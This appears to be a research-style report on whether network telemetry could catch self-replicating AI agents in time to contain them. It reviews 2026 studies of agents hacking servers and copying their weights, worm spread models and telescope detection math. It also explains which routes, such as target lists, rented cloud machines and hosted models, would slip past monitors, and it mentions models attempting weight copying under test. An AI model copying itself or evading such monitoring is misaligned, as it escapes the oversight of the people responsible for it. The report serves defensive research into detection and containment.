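# Could network telemetry detect self-replicating AI agents early enough to contain them?

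## The question and the terms it depends on

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other computers without human help. Worms have spread across networks since the 1980s. The major internet worms were easy to notice from outside because they looked for victims by trying internet addresses at random. Each infected machine tried to connect to huge numbers of addresses, many of which belonged to no machine, and network operators could record and count those attempts.

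In 2026 researchers showed that AI agents can also copy themselves from machine to machine. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and keep working towards a goal. A self-replicating AI agent sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. A replica is a working copy of a worm or an agent. A self-replicating agent doesn't need to try addresses at random. It may choose its targets, have to move a very large file, or rent computers as any customer does, so the records that revealed worms may or may not reveal an agent.

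Whether network telemetry could detect self-replicating agents early enough to contain them depends on how fast the replicas multiply, what traffic each new copy causes, which sensors that traffic passes, how long people take to recognise it, and how long they then take to act. Faster growth makes every delay more damaging. A team that needs a week to respond can cope with a replicator that doubles every month, but not with one that doubles every hour. If the traffic passes no sensor, the team's speed hardly matters, because telemetry cannot alert it.

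### What a worm copies and what an agent copies

An ordinary worm is small and exploits a fixed list of software flaws that its author chose in advance. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, worked this way. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that patching the listed flaws has therefore been enough to interrupt such a worm. The worm they built has no list. It uses a language model to examine each machine it reaches and work out an attack for that machine, so patching one flaw blocks only one of its possible attacks. This also means that no single attack pattern will appear in every intrusion.

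An agent has more to copy than a worm does:

- The **model weights** are the file of learned numbers that makes up the AI model. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, the file is about 119 gigabytes.
- The **harness** is the software around the model. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results, and keeps the loop going. With it travel the written instructions that give the agent its goal.
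- The **computer** has to be able to run the model and produce output, which engineers call inference. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs) with a lot of memory.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, counted a replication as successful once the copied model answered requests on the new machine. They tested separately whether the copy could attack another machine and produce a copy of its own. This distinction matters for estimates of growth because a copy that only answers requests does not spread further. Only copies that pass the second test make the population grow exponentially.

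### What network telemetry records

Network telemetry means records of network traffic. The most common kind is the flow record, which lists the basic facts of one connection, including the two addresses, the ports (numbers that indicate which service the connection is for), the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Many networks also keep logs of name lookups, in which a computer requests the numerical address for a name such as example.com, and firewall logs of the connections allowed or refused. A packet capture stores the traffic itself, including its contents, but takes so much disk space that operators usually capture only a small part of their traffic or keep it only briefly.

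Large operators often build their flow records from a sample of packets, say one in a thousand, so large transfers are more likely to appear in the records than small ones. A transfer of 119 gigabytes takes roughly 80 million packets of the usual maximum size, and the sample would include about 80,000 of them. The sample would miss a ten-packet connection entirely 99 times out of 100.

Encryption now covers most web traffic and nearly all remote administration of servers. It hides the contents of a connection but not the addresses, timing or volume. An observer looking for replication can therefore still notice a 119-gigabyte transfer, but cannot distinguish model weights from a backup or film archive of the same size. Encryption also hides the text that passes between an agent and a model on someone else's servers, although the company that runs the model can still read it.

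Air and colleagues list four signs of a replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual GPU load, new processes that serve a model, and scanning (trying many addresses or ports to find machines that respond). Transfers and scanning cross a network, but GPU load and new processes are visible only on the machine itself, which its owner may not be monitoring.

Where telemetry is collected matters as much as what it records. A company can record traffic at the edge of its own network but often has a poor view of traffic between machines inside it. An internet provider has flow records for its subscribers' connections but can't see what runs in their homes. A cloud company can measure traffic between the machines it rents out, and it also has customers' payment details. Researchers monitor blocks of unused addresses, known as network telescopes or darknets, and run decoy machines, known as honeypots.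 A telescope records only traffic sent to its unused addresses, so an agent that connects only to machines it has already identified would not appear there.

### Three ways to gain computers

**Breaking into servers with GPUs.** Air and colleagues tested this route. Their largest model needed two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on a single GPU. Few internet-facing servers have such hardware. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside a laboratory. They did not test that step, because their agents were given the name of the target. A long search for these rare servers could generate a lot of traffic. The copying, however, would resemble legitimate traffic, because large model transfers are routine around GPU servers.

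**Breaking into cheap consumer devices.** *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, considers television boxes, smart ovens and similar household equipment. These devices are plentiful and often badly secured, but they have very little computing power. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Anthropic's team ran a model of 26 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) across 15 Android television boxes and got 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that rate, a reply of 300 tokens takes about 13 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to break into one machine. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a doubling time (the time in which the number of replicas doubles) of days. Few households keep traffic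 records, so the internet provider is the most likely observer.

**Renting cloud machines.** An agent with money, earned or stolen, could open an account and start a server. Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable machine costs $1 to $2 an hour for their smaller models and $5 to $8 for the largest. A thousand replicas of the smaller models would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, so income would limit growth by this route, whereas the other two depend on a supply of vulnerable machines. Renting involves no scanning or break-in, and on the network it looks like any other customer setting up a server. Account and payment records would probably reveal more than network traffic.

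One agent could combine these routes. In the test network of Guan and colleagues, hacked machines with GPUs ran the model, and replicas on weaker devices sent queries to those machines. This let the worm spread to devices that did not hold the weights.

### Two kinds of replicator

A weight-carrying replicator copies its model's weights from the machine it is on, or downloads them again from a public site, and then runs them on the new machine. In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent copied the files directly. In some, it noticed that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and downloaded it from there, though nobody had suggested this. In flow records, a direct copy appears as a large transfer between two machines that may never have exchanged data before, while a download appears as a large transfer from a popular website.

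A hosted-model replicator copies only its harness and instructions, which can be tiny, and calls a model that a company runs. The rest of its traffic is a series of short encrypted exchanges with the AI company's address, much like those legitimate software produces all day. Some malware already makes decisions this way. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before it selects its next action. A replicator could use the same design, though consulting a hosted model does not in itself make a program a replicator.

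The hosted kind is harder to spot on the network but easier to shut down. Every replica depends on an account, and the company that runs the model can read the requests and close the account. If the replicas can use models from several companies, each company has to act. Guan and colleagues built their worm around a model that fits on one GPU so that it wouldn't need a provider, and they conclude that refusals and usage limits at AI companies are irrelevant to this type of worm. Because a replicator that carries its own weights has no account to close, somebody has to find and disable each copy.

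### Who starts it

A person might deliberately release a replicating agent, as criminals and intelligence services already release worms, or an agent might start copying itself without being asked. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as the nearer danger, since every model that replicated its own weights in their tests is free to download. An agent acting on its own could be running on a company's private model, in which case it would first have to get the weights out of the company or find a substitute. It is also uncertain whether an agent would try to replicate unprompted. Models have attempted to copy their weights in tests designed to provoke this, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues.

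An agent that escapes on its own and one that a person launches look much alike on a network. RepliBench, a test suite built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, deploying them on a computer, and persisting there. Both kinds of agent have to get through these stages, and copying a 119-gigabyte weights file moves the same amount of data in either case. The differences are mostly in where replication starts and whether a person directs or restarts it. An agent that escapes from an AI company has to leave through that company's network, which is a good place to put a sensor. A person can start from anywhere, send the replicas orders (which adds traffic), and launch a new batch after the first is gone.

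### Where things stand

AI agents have replicated themselves in laboratory tests. In 2026 Air and colleagues had an agent hack a chain of prepared servers on three continents and install its full model on each, and Guan and colleagues had theirs spread through an isolated network of 33 machines. Replication through consumer devices is less settled. In Anthropic's copying test, the model directing the work ran on a separate server, and the emulated devices had an open port that required no login. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking, according to The Dispute Index. His objection is fair for that test, since the devices could not run the model doing the copying, but it does not apply to the other two studies. Anthropic itself wrote in its paper, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted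 in Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

Press coverage up to late October 2026 included no confirmed case of AI self-replication outside a laboratory. The nearest report, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026), describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models, hijacks them and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Hijacking models that already run elsewhere is closely related to replication, but it would count as replication in the sense used here only if the agent also set up working copies of itself.

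### What "early enough" means

It is tempting to ask whether defenders would notice within a day, or a week. Air and colleagues make a comparison of this sort: each copy in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. The interval between a break-in and its discovery is the dwell time. But ten days has no fixed meaning for a growing population. If the replicas double every four days, their number rises about sixfold in that time. If they doubled every hour, ten days would hold 240 doublings, and the agent would have run out of computers long before. (The 30 to 60 minutes is the time for one copy to a target the agent already has, so the real doubling time would be longer.)

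Containment is better defined as holding the number of replicas at or below a chosen limit and then reducing it. Suppose that N replicas exist when somebody recognises the spread, that the response takes effect after a time R, and that the number doubles every T until then. There will be N × 2^(R/T) replicas when the response takes effect. Detection is early enough if that number is no higher than the limit.

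If the limit is 1,000 replicas and a response takes two days, the agents must be detected by the time there are about 700 replicas if their number doubles every four days, 250 if it doubles every day, and three if it doubles every six hours. If it doubles every hour, no detection is early enough, and only a faster response would help.

There is no agreed figure for the limit, and a single figure would probably not make sense, because the difficulty of containing replicas depends on where they run. One security team could switch off a thousand replicas on a single cloud company's servers, but a thousand replicas on television boxes in separate homes would be running on devices owned by a thousand people, most of whom have never looked at the settings.

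## How fast past worms spread

Researchers have measured how quickly several internet worms doubled the number of machines they infected. Doubling times ranged from seconds for Slammer in 2003 to more than an hour for Mirai in 2016. A simple model explains much of the difference. It also shows which findings about worms depend on random probing and so may not apply to AI agents.

### The epidemic model

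The worms discussed here picked their targets from the internet's 32-bit addresses, of which there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that N of those addresses belong to machines with the weakness that a worm exploits. (N counted replicas in the containment formula above; in this model it counts vulnerable machines.) Each infected machine picks addresses at random and sends s probes a second, a probe being one attempt to reach one address. A probe has a chance of N/2^32 of reaching a vulnerable machine, so at the start of an outbreak each copy finds new victims at a rate, per second, of

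K = sN/2^32

Later on, many probes reach machines that already have the worm. Once I machines are infected, only a fraction 1 − I/N of the hits add a new copy. All I copies are probing at the same time, so the total grows at the rate

dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N)

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver derived this equation for the Code Red worm in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). It is the logistic equation, which also describes how a disease spreads through a fixed-size population where anyone can infect anyone else.

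While I is small compared with N, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with the number of copies multiplying by e^(Kt) in time t. The doubling time is therefore ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. The worm adds the most machines per second when it has infected half of the vulnerable ones. After that, most hits land on machines that are already infected, and the last few vulnerable machines take a long time to find. A graph of infections against time therefore looks like a stretched S, with a flat start, a steep middle and a flat top.

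A worm spreads faster when more machines are vulnerable, because each probe is more likely to hit one. If the number of vulnerable machines doubles, the infection's doubling time halves, and the worm needs only one more doubling to infect them all.

The model assumes that every copy probes at the same speed, that nobody patches or switches off a machine during the outbreak, and that no firewall blocks the worm. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, by Zou, Gong and Towsley, adds the countermeasures that users and internet providers took and the congestion that the worm caused.

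### Slammer: ten seconds on paper

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that each copy sent about 4,000 probes a second during the early growth, and that their monitors recorded the worm coming from 74,856 addresses in the first half hour. With s = 4,000 and N = 75,000, K is 300 million divided by 4.3 billion, or 0.07 a second. Each copy should therefore have found a victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of copies should have doubled every 10 seconds.

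*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a preliminary report by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one. The apparent close match is partly an accident. The report calculates this figure as 1/K, using a measured K of 7 a minute, but 1/K is the average time one copy takes to infect one other machine. New copies start infecting machines before that time is up, so the population grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in 8.5 seconds. With K at 7 a minute, it doubles in about 6 seconds.

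This difference matters for planning a response. If neither runs out of machines to infect, a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds grows about 1,000-fold in 85 seconds, while one with a K of 7 a minute grows about 20,000-fold.

So the real worm spread about 1.7 times as fast as calculated. An undercount of victims could explain some of the difference. At 4,000 probes a second, a K of 7 a minute would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines, and Moore and colleagues were sure that more machines were infected than the 74,856 they saw. Mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator meant that each copy probed only part of the address space, so some copies would never have probed an address the researchers were watching.

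The best available record of the outbreak's first minutes came from an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received. The logging failed for a while about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak. The other records were samples, too coarse to time events to the second.

Slammer stopped following the simple model after about three minutes, when its probe rate abruptly levelled out at a little over 55 million probes a second across the whole internet. If 75,000 copies had each kept sending 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million, more than the links could carry. Copies at the same site shared one internet connection, so each new infection there took bandwidth from the earlier ones, and some networks failed altogether under the load. Under the simple model, the worm would have reached 90 per cent of its victims in a little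 over three minutes, but it actually took up to ten.

Slammer still spread far too fast for anyone to stop. Within an hour, many sites had blocked the port it used. Blocking was unusually easy because hardly any important traffic used that port. This relieved the congested links but protected almost no machines, since nearly every vulnerable one was already infected.

### Code Red, Witty and Mirai

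**Code Red** attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001. Its two versions form a natural experiment because they used the same attack but chose addresses differently. In the first, every copy started its random-number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. They mostly reached machines that were already infected or not vulnerable, and the worm spread slowly. The second version gave each copy a different starting value and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July.

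That count comes from *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, who monitored one block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses and two much smaller blocks. They counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two web connection requests to nonexistent machines. At the peak they saw more than 2,000 new infections a minute. They don't know how long that lasted, because a campus router began filtering out the worm's traffic at about the same time and cut off their main monitor. They reconstructed the rest of the day partly from sampled flow records.

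Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the rate at which probes arrived at another site and got a K of 1.8 an hour, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes. Later papers usually repeat a figure of 37 minutes. This is probably another case of 1/K being given as the doubling time, since 1/K is 37 minutes when K is about 1.6 an hour.

The same calculation is less accurate for Code Red than for Slammer. Each copy of Code Red sent about 11 probes a second, which with 359,000 vulnerable machines gives a doubling time of 13 minutes, well below either figure. One likely reason is that fewer vulnerable machines were switched on, and so could be infected, in the early hours. When Moore and colleagues tracked the worm in August, the number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. They suspect that many were office computers whose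 users didn't know they were running a web server. For these two worms, multiplying probe rate by population seems to predict growth to within a factor of about two.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, as its author had programmed it to, and started again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of only 0.7 an hour for the August outbreak. Since the worm had not changed, they inferred that people had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in between. But when Moore and colleagues tested random samples of the machines infected in July, they found that only 32 per cent had been patched before the worm returned, despite heavy news coverage, and 64 per cent afterwards. Their survey is better evidence about patching, because other factors can also lower a fitted K.

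**Witty**, released in March 2004, attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that it infected most of its roughly 12,000 possible victims in about 45 minutes. A network telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses recorded 110 infected machines within ten seconds of the first packet and 160 within thirty. A single copy scanning at random could not have spread that fast, because even at the highest average speed in the paper, 970 packets a second, it would have needed about six minutes to find one victim. Whoever released Witty must have started it from a prepared list of targets or from machines they already controlled.

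Shannon and Moore give no doubling time, but the model gives 12 minutes at the worm's average speed over the whole outbreak, 357 packets a second, and 4 minutes at its peak speed. The 4-minute figure fits better because, starting from 160 machines at peak speed, the model reaches 95 per cent of the population in 45 minutes, roughly as the real worm did. Starting from 160 machines saved the worm about half an hour, since a single copy would have needed seven more doublings. The worm therefore skipped the slow start of the S-curve, when defenders have the fewest infected machines to deal with.

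**Mirai** attacked cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016 by guessing their passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) tracked it for seven months with a network telescope of 4.7 million IP addresses. Its probes were easy to identify because a field that should have held a random number held the target's address. The paper reports an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but no single doubling time fits its other counts. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after twenty hours, so its first few doublings took minutes and the later ones took hours.

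Mirai first appeared on 1 August and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September. In late November, a new variant that exploited a flaw in home routers briefly pushed the total to 600,000. By the end of February, the total had fallen to about 100,000. One Colombian provider's network lost 38,589 infected devices, 98.5 per cent of its total, which suggests that some providers had intervened.

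Infected machines are hard to count over a long outbreak because internet providers reassign addresses, so one machine can appear under several. Over two weeks in August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red coming from two million addresses, but never from more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Mirai's probes came from 55.4 million addresses, more than ninety times its peak size, so Antonakakis and colleagues counted only the devices that were probing at the start of each hour. Estimates of the number of AI replicas based on a list of suspicious addresses would have the same problem.

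| Worm | Machines infected | Published doubling time | Doubling time from ln 2/K | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | 37 minutes | 23 minutes | under 14 hours |
| Slammer (2003) | at least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 90% within 10 minutes |
| Witty (2004) | about 12,000 | none | 4 to 12 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| Mirai (2016) | 200,000–300,000, briefly 600,000 | 75 minutes | no fitted K | weeks |

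The Witty range comes from measured probe speeds, while the Code Red and Slammer figures in the same column come from values of K fitted to observed growth.

### What set the pace

Slammer and Code Red both probed random addresses. Slammer grew a few hundred times faster because the two worms delivered themselves differently, even though Code Red had nearly five times as many vulnerable machines to find.

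Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which was enough to infect a vulnerable machine. A copy could send the packet to one address after another without waiting for replies, so only the speed of its connection limited its rate. The fastest copy that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 probes a second.

Code Red was about ten times larger than Slammer, and it had to send a connection request and wait for a reply before sending its code. Most random addresses have no machine that will reply, so each copy spent most of its time waiting for attempts to time out. It ran 99 attempts at once but made only 11 probes a second, or about nine seconds per attempt, and a faster internet connection would hardly have helped.

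Witty, like Slammer, sent itself in single packets as fast as the connection allowed. It spread more slowly because about a sixth as many machines were vulnerable to it and it sent fewer packets per second on average.

Mirai did not wait for replies while probing either, but most of the devices it infected were weak. More than half probed at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second, about 6,000 times slower than Slammer. Mirai also had to guess a password, whereas the other three worms exploited software flaws. On each visit it tried 10 username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. It therefore had about a one-in-six chance of getting into a device that used a pair on the list, and the model has to multiply K by that chance. After a successful guess, the copy reported the device to a central server, and a separate program installed the worm. Antonakakis and colleagues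 suggest that the password guessing, the separate installation program and the weak hardware could each have slowed Mirai, but their data doesn't separate the three effects.

An AI agent also has a slow step. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make one copy, and Slammer could have run its entire course several times in that period. The logistic equation would still describe agents that multiply at a steady rate among a limited number of suitable machines, but K would depend on how long a break-in takes, how often it succeeds and how quickly the agent finds its next target. The formula sN/2^32 applies only to random probing.

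Random probing also takes many probes per victim. Early in an outbreak, a worm sends an average of 2^32/N probes to find each new victim, where N is the number of vulnerable machines: about 12,000 for Code Red, 57,000 for Slammer and 360,000 for Witty. A worm that probed a hundred times more slowly would still send just as many per victim. An agent that starts with a list of good targets would avoid almost all of these probes.

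### Why internet-wide worms became rarer

Outbreaks on this scale are now uncommon. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, using data that Tom Johansmeyer collected. Thirteen of them appeared by the end of 2004. The other four are Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Individual hackers released many of the early worms, while criminal groups or states were behind the last four.

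Halstead and Righetti credit better defences. Most of the early worms travelled by email and needed somebody to open an attachment, and spam filters made that much harder from 2003 onwards. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule the same year. In 2004 it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5 to 90 per cent. Automatic updates shrink N, which slows a worm as well as reducing the number of victims. They would have helped more against worms like Code Red and Slammer, because Microsoft had released patches about three weeks before Code Red's big outbreak and about six months before Slammer's, than against Witty, which began spreading the day after the flaw and its fix were announced.

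The fall is less steep for worms that spread without help from a user, the kind the model covers. Of the 17 worms, seven could do this. Four of them appeared between 2001 and 2004 and three afterwards, so most of the drop in the total comes from the disappearance of email worms.

The list also omits some worms, including Witty and Mirai. It includes a worm only if it hit a significant number of companies and a public source put the damage above $800 million. Halstead and Righetti distrust many of those damage figures, but they see no reason why the exaggeration should have changed over time, and they treat the list as weak evidence that the decline is real. Mirai's absence matters more here than Witty's because at its peak Mirai was on more than twice as many machines as WannaCry. Regular Windows updates did not protect the cameras and home routers with default passwords that it infected,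 and many of those devices had no good way to receive a patch. Zhou and Freeman propose household devices as hosts for self-replicating AI too, so the decline of worms on office computers offers little reassurance about that route.

For ordinary computers, Halstead and Righetti think attackers are limited mainly by a shortage of what they call elite exploits. These work over the network against more than ten million systems, give the attacker administrator rights or higher, and need no action from the victim. Exploits developed by the US National Security Agency leaked in April 2017, and WannaCry and NotPetya both used them within two months.

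AI could end that shortage. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and experienced forecasters when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit in three months. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. They answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large jump in exploit-writing ability, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative.

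Their estimates cover only worms that cannot change their own code after release. A shortage of elite exploits would limit a worm like Guan and colleagues' much less, because it devises a separate attack for each machine.

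## How unused addresses reveal a scanning worm

A network telescope can record a randomly probing worm without access to any infected computer. Its operator announces a block of unused addresses to the rest of the internet, so routers deliver packets to it, but puts no computers there. The telescope has no users, websites or mail, so nobody has a good reason to contact it. On an ordinary network, a security team has to pick out a few malicious connections from millions of legitimate ones.

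### What arrives at an empty address

For each packet, an operator can store the time, the sender's and recipient's addresses, the two ports, and the flags, which mark the packet's role, such as a request to open a connection or a reply to one. Merit Network, which runs a research network in Michigan, has kept such records since 2005. *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the archive exceeds 390 terabytes.

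A telescope only sometimes captures the attack itself. Slammer and Witty each fit in a single packet, so telescopes received them whole. Code Red needed a reply to its connection request before it could send its code, and an ordinary telescope never replies, so telescopes received only the requests. Attacks on websites and remote logins also need a connection, so a telescope usually shows who tried to connect and on which port, but not what they would have done next.

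Much of the traffic is unrelated to worms. Some is backscatter from the victims of denial-of-service attacks. The attacker floods a server with packets that carry forged return addresses, the server replies to those addresses, and some replies reach the telescope. Other packets come from mistakes, such as a mistyped address or a program that keeps contacting a server that has moved.

The flags separate most backscatter from scanning, because a scanner sends requests and a flooded server sends replies. Mistakes usually produce repeated packets to one or a few addresses, while a scanner works through many. Analysts therefore call a sender a scanner only if it tries a minimum number of addresses, commonly 25 on one port within a few minutes. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, found that 25 suited a telescope of more than ten million addresses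 but was too strict for small ones, where they used 15 or 10. On the large telescope, raising the minimum from 2 to 25 cut the number of senders in this class from 1.2 million to 47,000, though some of those removed moved into other classes of scanner.

Forged return addresses can also make an outbreak appear where there is none. Degen, Kempen and colleagues, in *Through a Smaller Lens* (2026), examined a week of traffic from April 2025 and found two bursts in which the number of apparent senders reached 79 and 18 times the average. They attributed both bursts to forged addresses and removed them. An automatic system that only counted new senders might have raised two false alarms that week.

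### How big a telescope needs to be

Suppose a telescope covers a share p of all addresses, and an infected machine sends r probes a second to random addresses. Each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p. In T seconds the machine sends rT probes, and they all miss with probability (1 − p)^(rT). The chance that the telescope receives at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(rT)

*Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) calculates how long a telescope, or monitored block of unused addresses, takes to receive a probe from a machine that sends 10 a second, about the speed of Code Red. A telescope with 1/256 of all addresses has a 95 per cent chance of receiving one within about 77 seconds. For the same chance, a telescope with 1/65,536 of all addresses needs about 5.5 hours, one with 256 addresses needs 58 days, and one with a single address needs more than 40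 years.

The formula depends only on the number of probes sent, which is the rate multiplied by the time. For a 95 per cent chance that the telescope receives at least one probe, a copy must send about 3/p probes, or roughly 770 if the telescope has 1/256 of all addresses. Code Red needed about 12,000 probes to find each early victim, so a telescope of that size would almost always have received a probe from a new copy before the copy infected anything, even if the worm had scanned more slowly.

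The same formula shows that a telescope is unlikely to detect a machine that sends few probes. Moore and colleagues calculate that a machine probing only ten random addresses has less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching even the larger telescope.

A single packet is also weak evidence, since it could result from a mistake or a corrupted address. If an analyst waits for five packets from the same machine, the wait grows from 77 seconds to nearly four minutes, or from 5.5 hours to about 17.

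A small telescope also misrepresents a worm's growth. When Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, the number of infected machines that had reached the larger telescope followed the true curve almost exactly. The curve from the smaller one was late and had the wrong shape, because many machines had been infected for hours before one of their probes reached it. In any one hour, the smaller telescope would receive probes from less than 43 per cent of the infected machines. Counting probes instead of machines avoids this delay, but it can't distinguish many slow machines from a few fast ones.

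### Telling an outbreak from background noise

A telescope can receive a worm's first probes without anyone noticing, because other scanners are probing it all the time. Ordinary scanning also comes in bursts, so an alarm triggered by a fixed level of traffic would often go off when there was no worm. In *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003) proposed looking for a trend of exponential growth instead, because a worm's traffic grows this way at first and they expected that other bursts would not.

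Their design has a warning centre that collects reports from two kinds of monitor. One kind logs traffic coming in to unused addresses, as a telescope does. The other watches traffic leaving a network, where it can capture most of the probes from an infected machine inside and so measure how fast the worm probes and how it picks addresses. The centre then works through these steps:

1. For each port, it counts the incoming probes in every interval and compares the count with a threshold. In the simulations, the threshold was twice the average background.
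2. If the count is over the threshold for three intervals in a row, the centre starts a Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate each time a new, noisy measurement arrives.
3. The filter estimates α, the number of machines that each copy infects per interval. This is the K of the epidemic model, measured per interval instead of per second.
4. If the estimate settles around a constant positive value, the centre declares a worm. If it settles around zero or keeps jumping about, the centre treats the traffic as noise.

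The filter works from a version of the epidemic model that moves in steps:

I(t) = (1 + α) I(t−1) − (α/N) I(t−1)²

Here I(t) is the number of infected machines after t intervals and N is the number of vulnerable ones. The monitors don't observe I directly. They know only C(t), the number of infected machines that have reached them so far. If each copy sends η probes per interval, a copy that has not yet reached them will do so in the next interval with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^η. Zou and colleagues use this to correct the count:

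I(t) ≈ C(t) + (C(t+1) − C(t))/q

The correction uses the number of copies first seen in one interval to estimate how many are still uncounted. It worked well in a simulation with 131,072 monitored addresses. With 16,384, the result was very noisy because dividing by a small q magnifies random fluctuations.

For the main test, Zou and colleagues simulated Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines, ten initial infections and about a million monitored addresses (1/4,096 of the total). In the run they describe in detail, the filter started after 128 minutes. The worm had infected 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 199 minutes and 2 per cent after 223, and the estimate of α settled between those times. In their Slammer simulation, the estimate had settled by the time the worm reached 1 per cent, after 45 seconds.

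For Code Red, one or two per cent means 3,600 to 7,200 infected machines. If the limit for containment were 1,000 replicas, as in the earlier example, the alarm would come too late however fast the response. The growth rate in the simulation implies that about 440 machines were infected when the filter started, so that number doubled three or four times before the filter identified the traffic as a worm's. For Slammer, the alarm would have come about two minutes before most vulnerable machines were infected.

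The test conditions also favoured the detector. Zou and colleagues had background data from only one network and one port, and they assumed the same noise for Slammer because they had no data for it. Their filter also relies on smooth growth. Rohloff and Basar compared the standard epidemic equation with a model in which each infection is random, and found that the two differ most at the start and end of an outbreak. To check the effect of this randomness, Zou and colleagues repeated the Code Red simulation 100 times. The time to reach 2 per cent varied from 200 to 258 minutes, and the detector did no worse when the worm spread faster.

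A bigger difficulty is the growth in background traffic. The network that supplied their data received about 110 probes an hour on the standard web port, spread over 65,536 unused addresses. Ismail and colleagues sampled one hour a week of Merit's traffic in 2024, and their figures imply about 1.4 packets an hour on that port for each address, roughly 800 times the earlier rate. At that level, a worm with Code Red's probe rate would have to infect about 280,000 of its 360,000 possible victims before it doubled the traffic and crossed the threshold. A worm as fast as Slammer would have to infect only about 400 machines.

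Operators could do better by removing known scanners first. Ismail and colleagues cite earlier research in which 0.28 per cent of scans produced nearly 80 per cent of scanning traffic. Removing a similar share of traffic today would bring the 280,000 down to about 56,000, which is still 16 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Operators could also lower the threshold, though this would start the filter more often. A worm on a little-used port would stand out much sooner, but a slow worm on a busy port today is unlikely to be detected at the 1 to 2 per cent seen in the 2003 simulations.

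### When the assumptions fail

All these results assume that the worm picks addresses at random from the whole internet. Many worms have instead probed addresses near the infected machine more often, since neighbouring computers often share the same weakness. Moore and colleagues point out that this bias changes the effective size of a telescope. If a worm sent only one probe in eight to random addresses and the rest to its neighbours, a distant telescope with 1/256 of all addresses would need about ten minutes instead of 77 seconds, which is a tolerable delay.

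The 2003 worm Blaster scanned addresses in sequence, so a single large block of monitored addresses could miss an infected machine for a long time and then receive many probes from it at once. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005), in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms*, showed that monitored addresses should be as spread out as possible to catch such a worm.

A list of targets is more damaging to a telescope, because a worm working from the list sends nothing to unused addresses. Zou and colleagues simulated a worm that infected a list of 1,000 vulnerable machines before switching to random probing. They assumed that the monitors received nothing until the switch. The 1,000 machines then started probing together, which triggered the filter at once, and the detector still recognised the worm when it had infected 1 to 2 per cent of vulnerable machines. If the worm had never switched,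 the telescope would have recorded nothing, and an AI agent that can look for its own targets may never need to switch.

Telescopes also can't detect scanning within private networks. Organisations give most of their internal machines addresses from reserved ranges, such as those beginning with 10, and routers on the public internet do not forward traffic to them. A worm can therefore probe every machine in an office without one packet reaching a telescope, and only sensors inside the organisation could record the probes.

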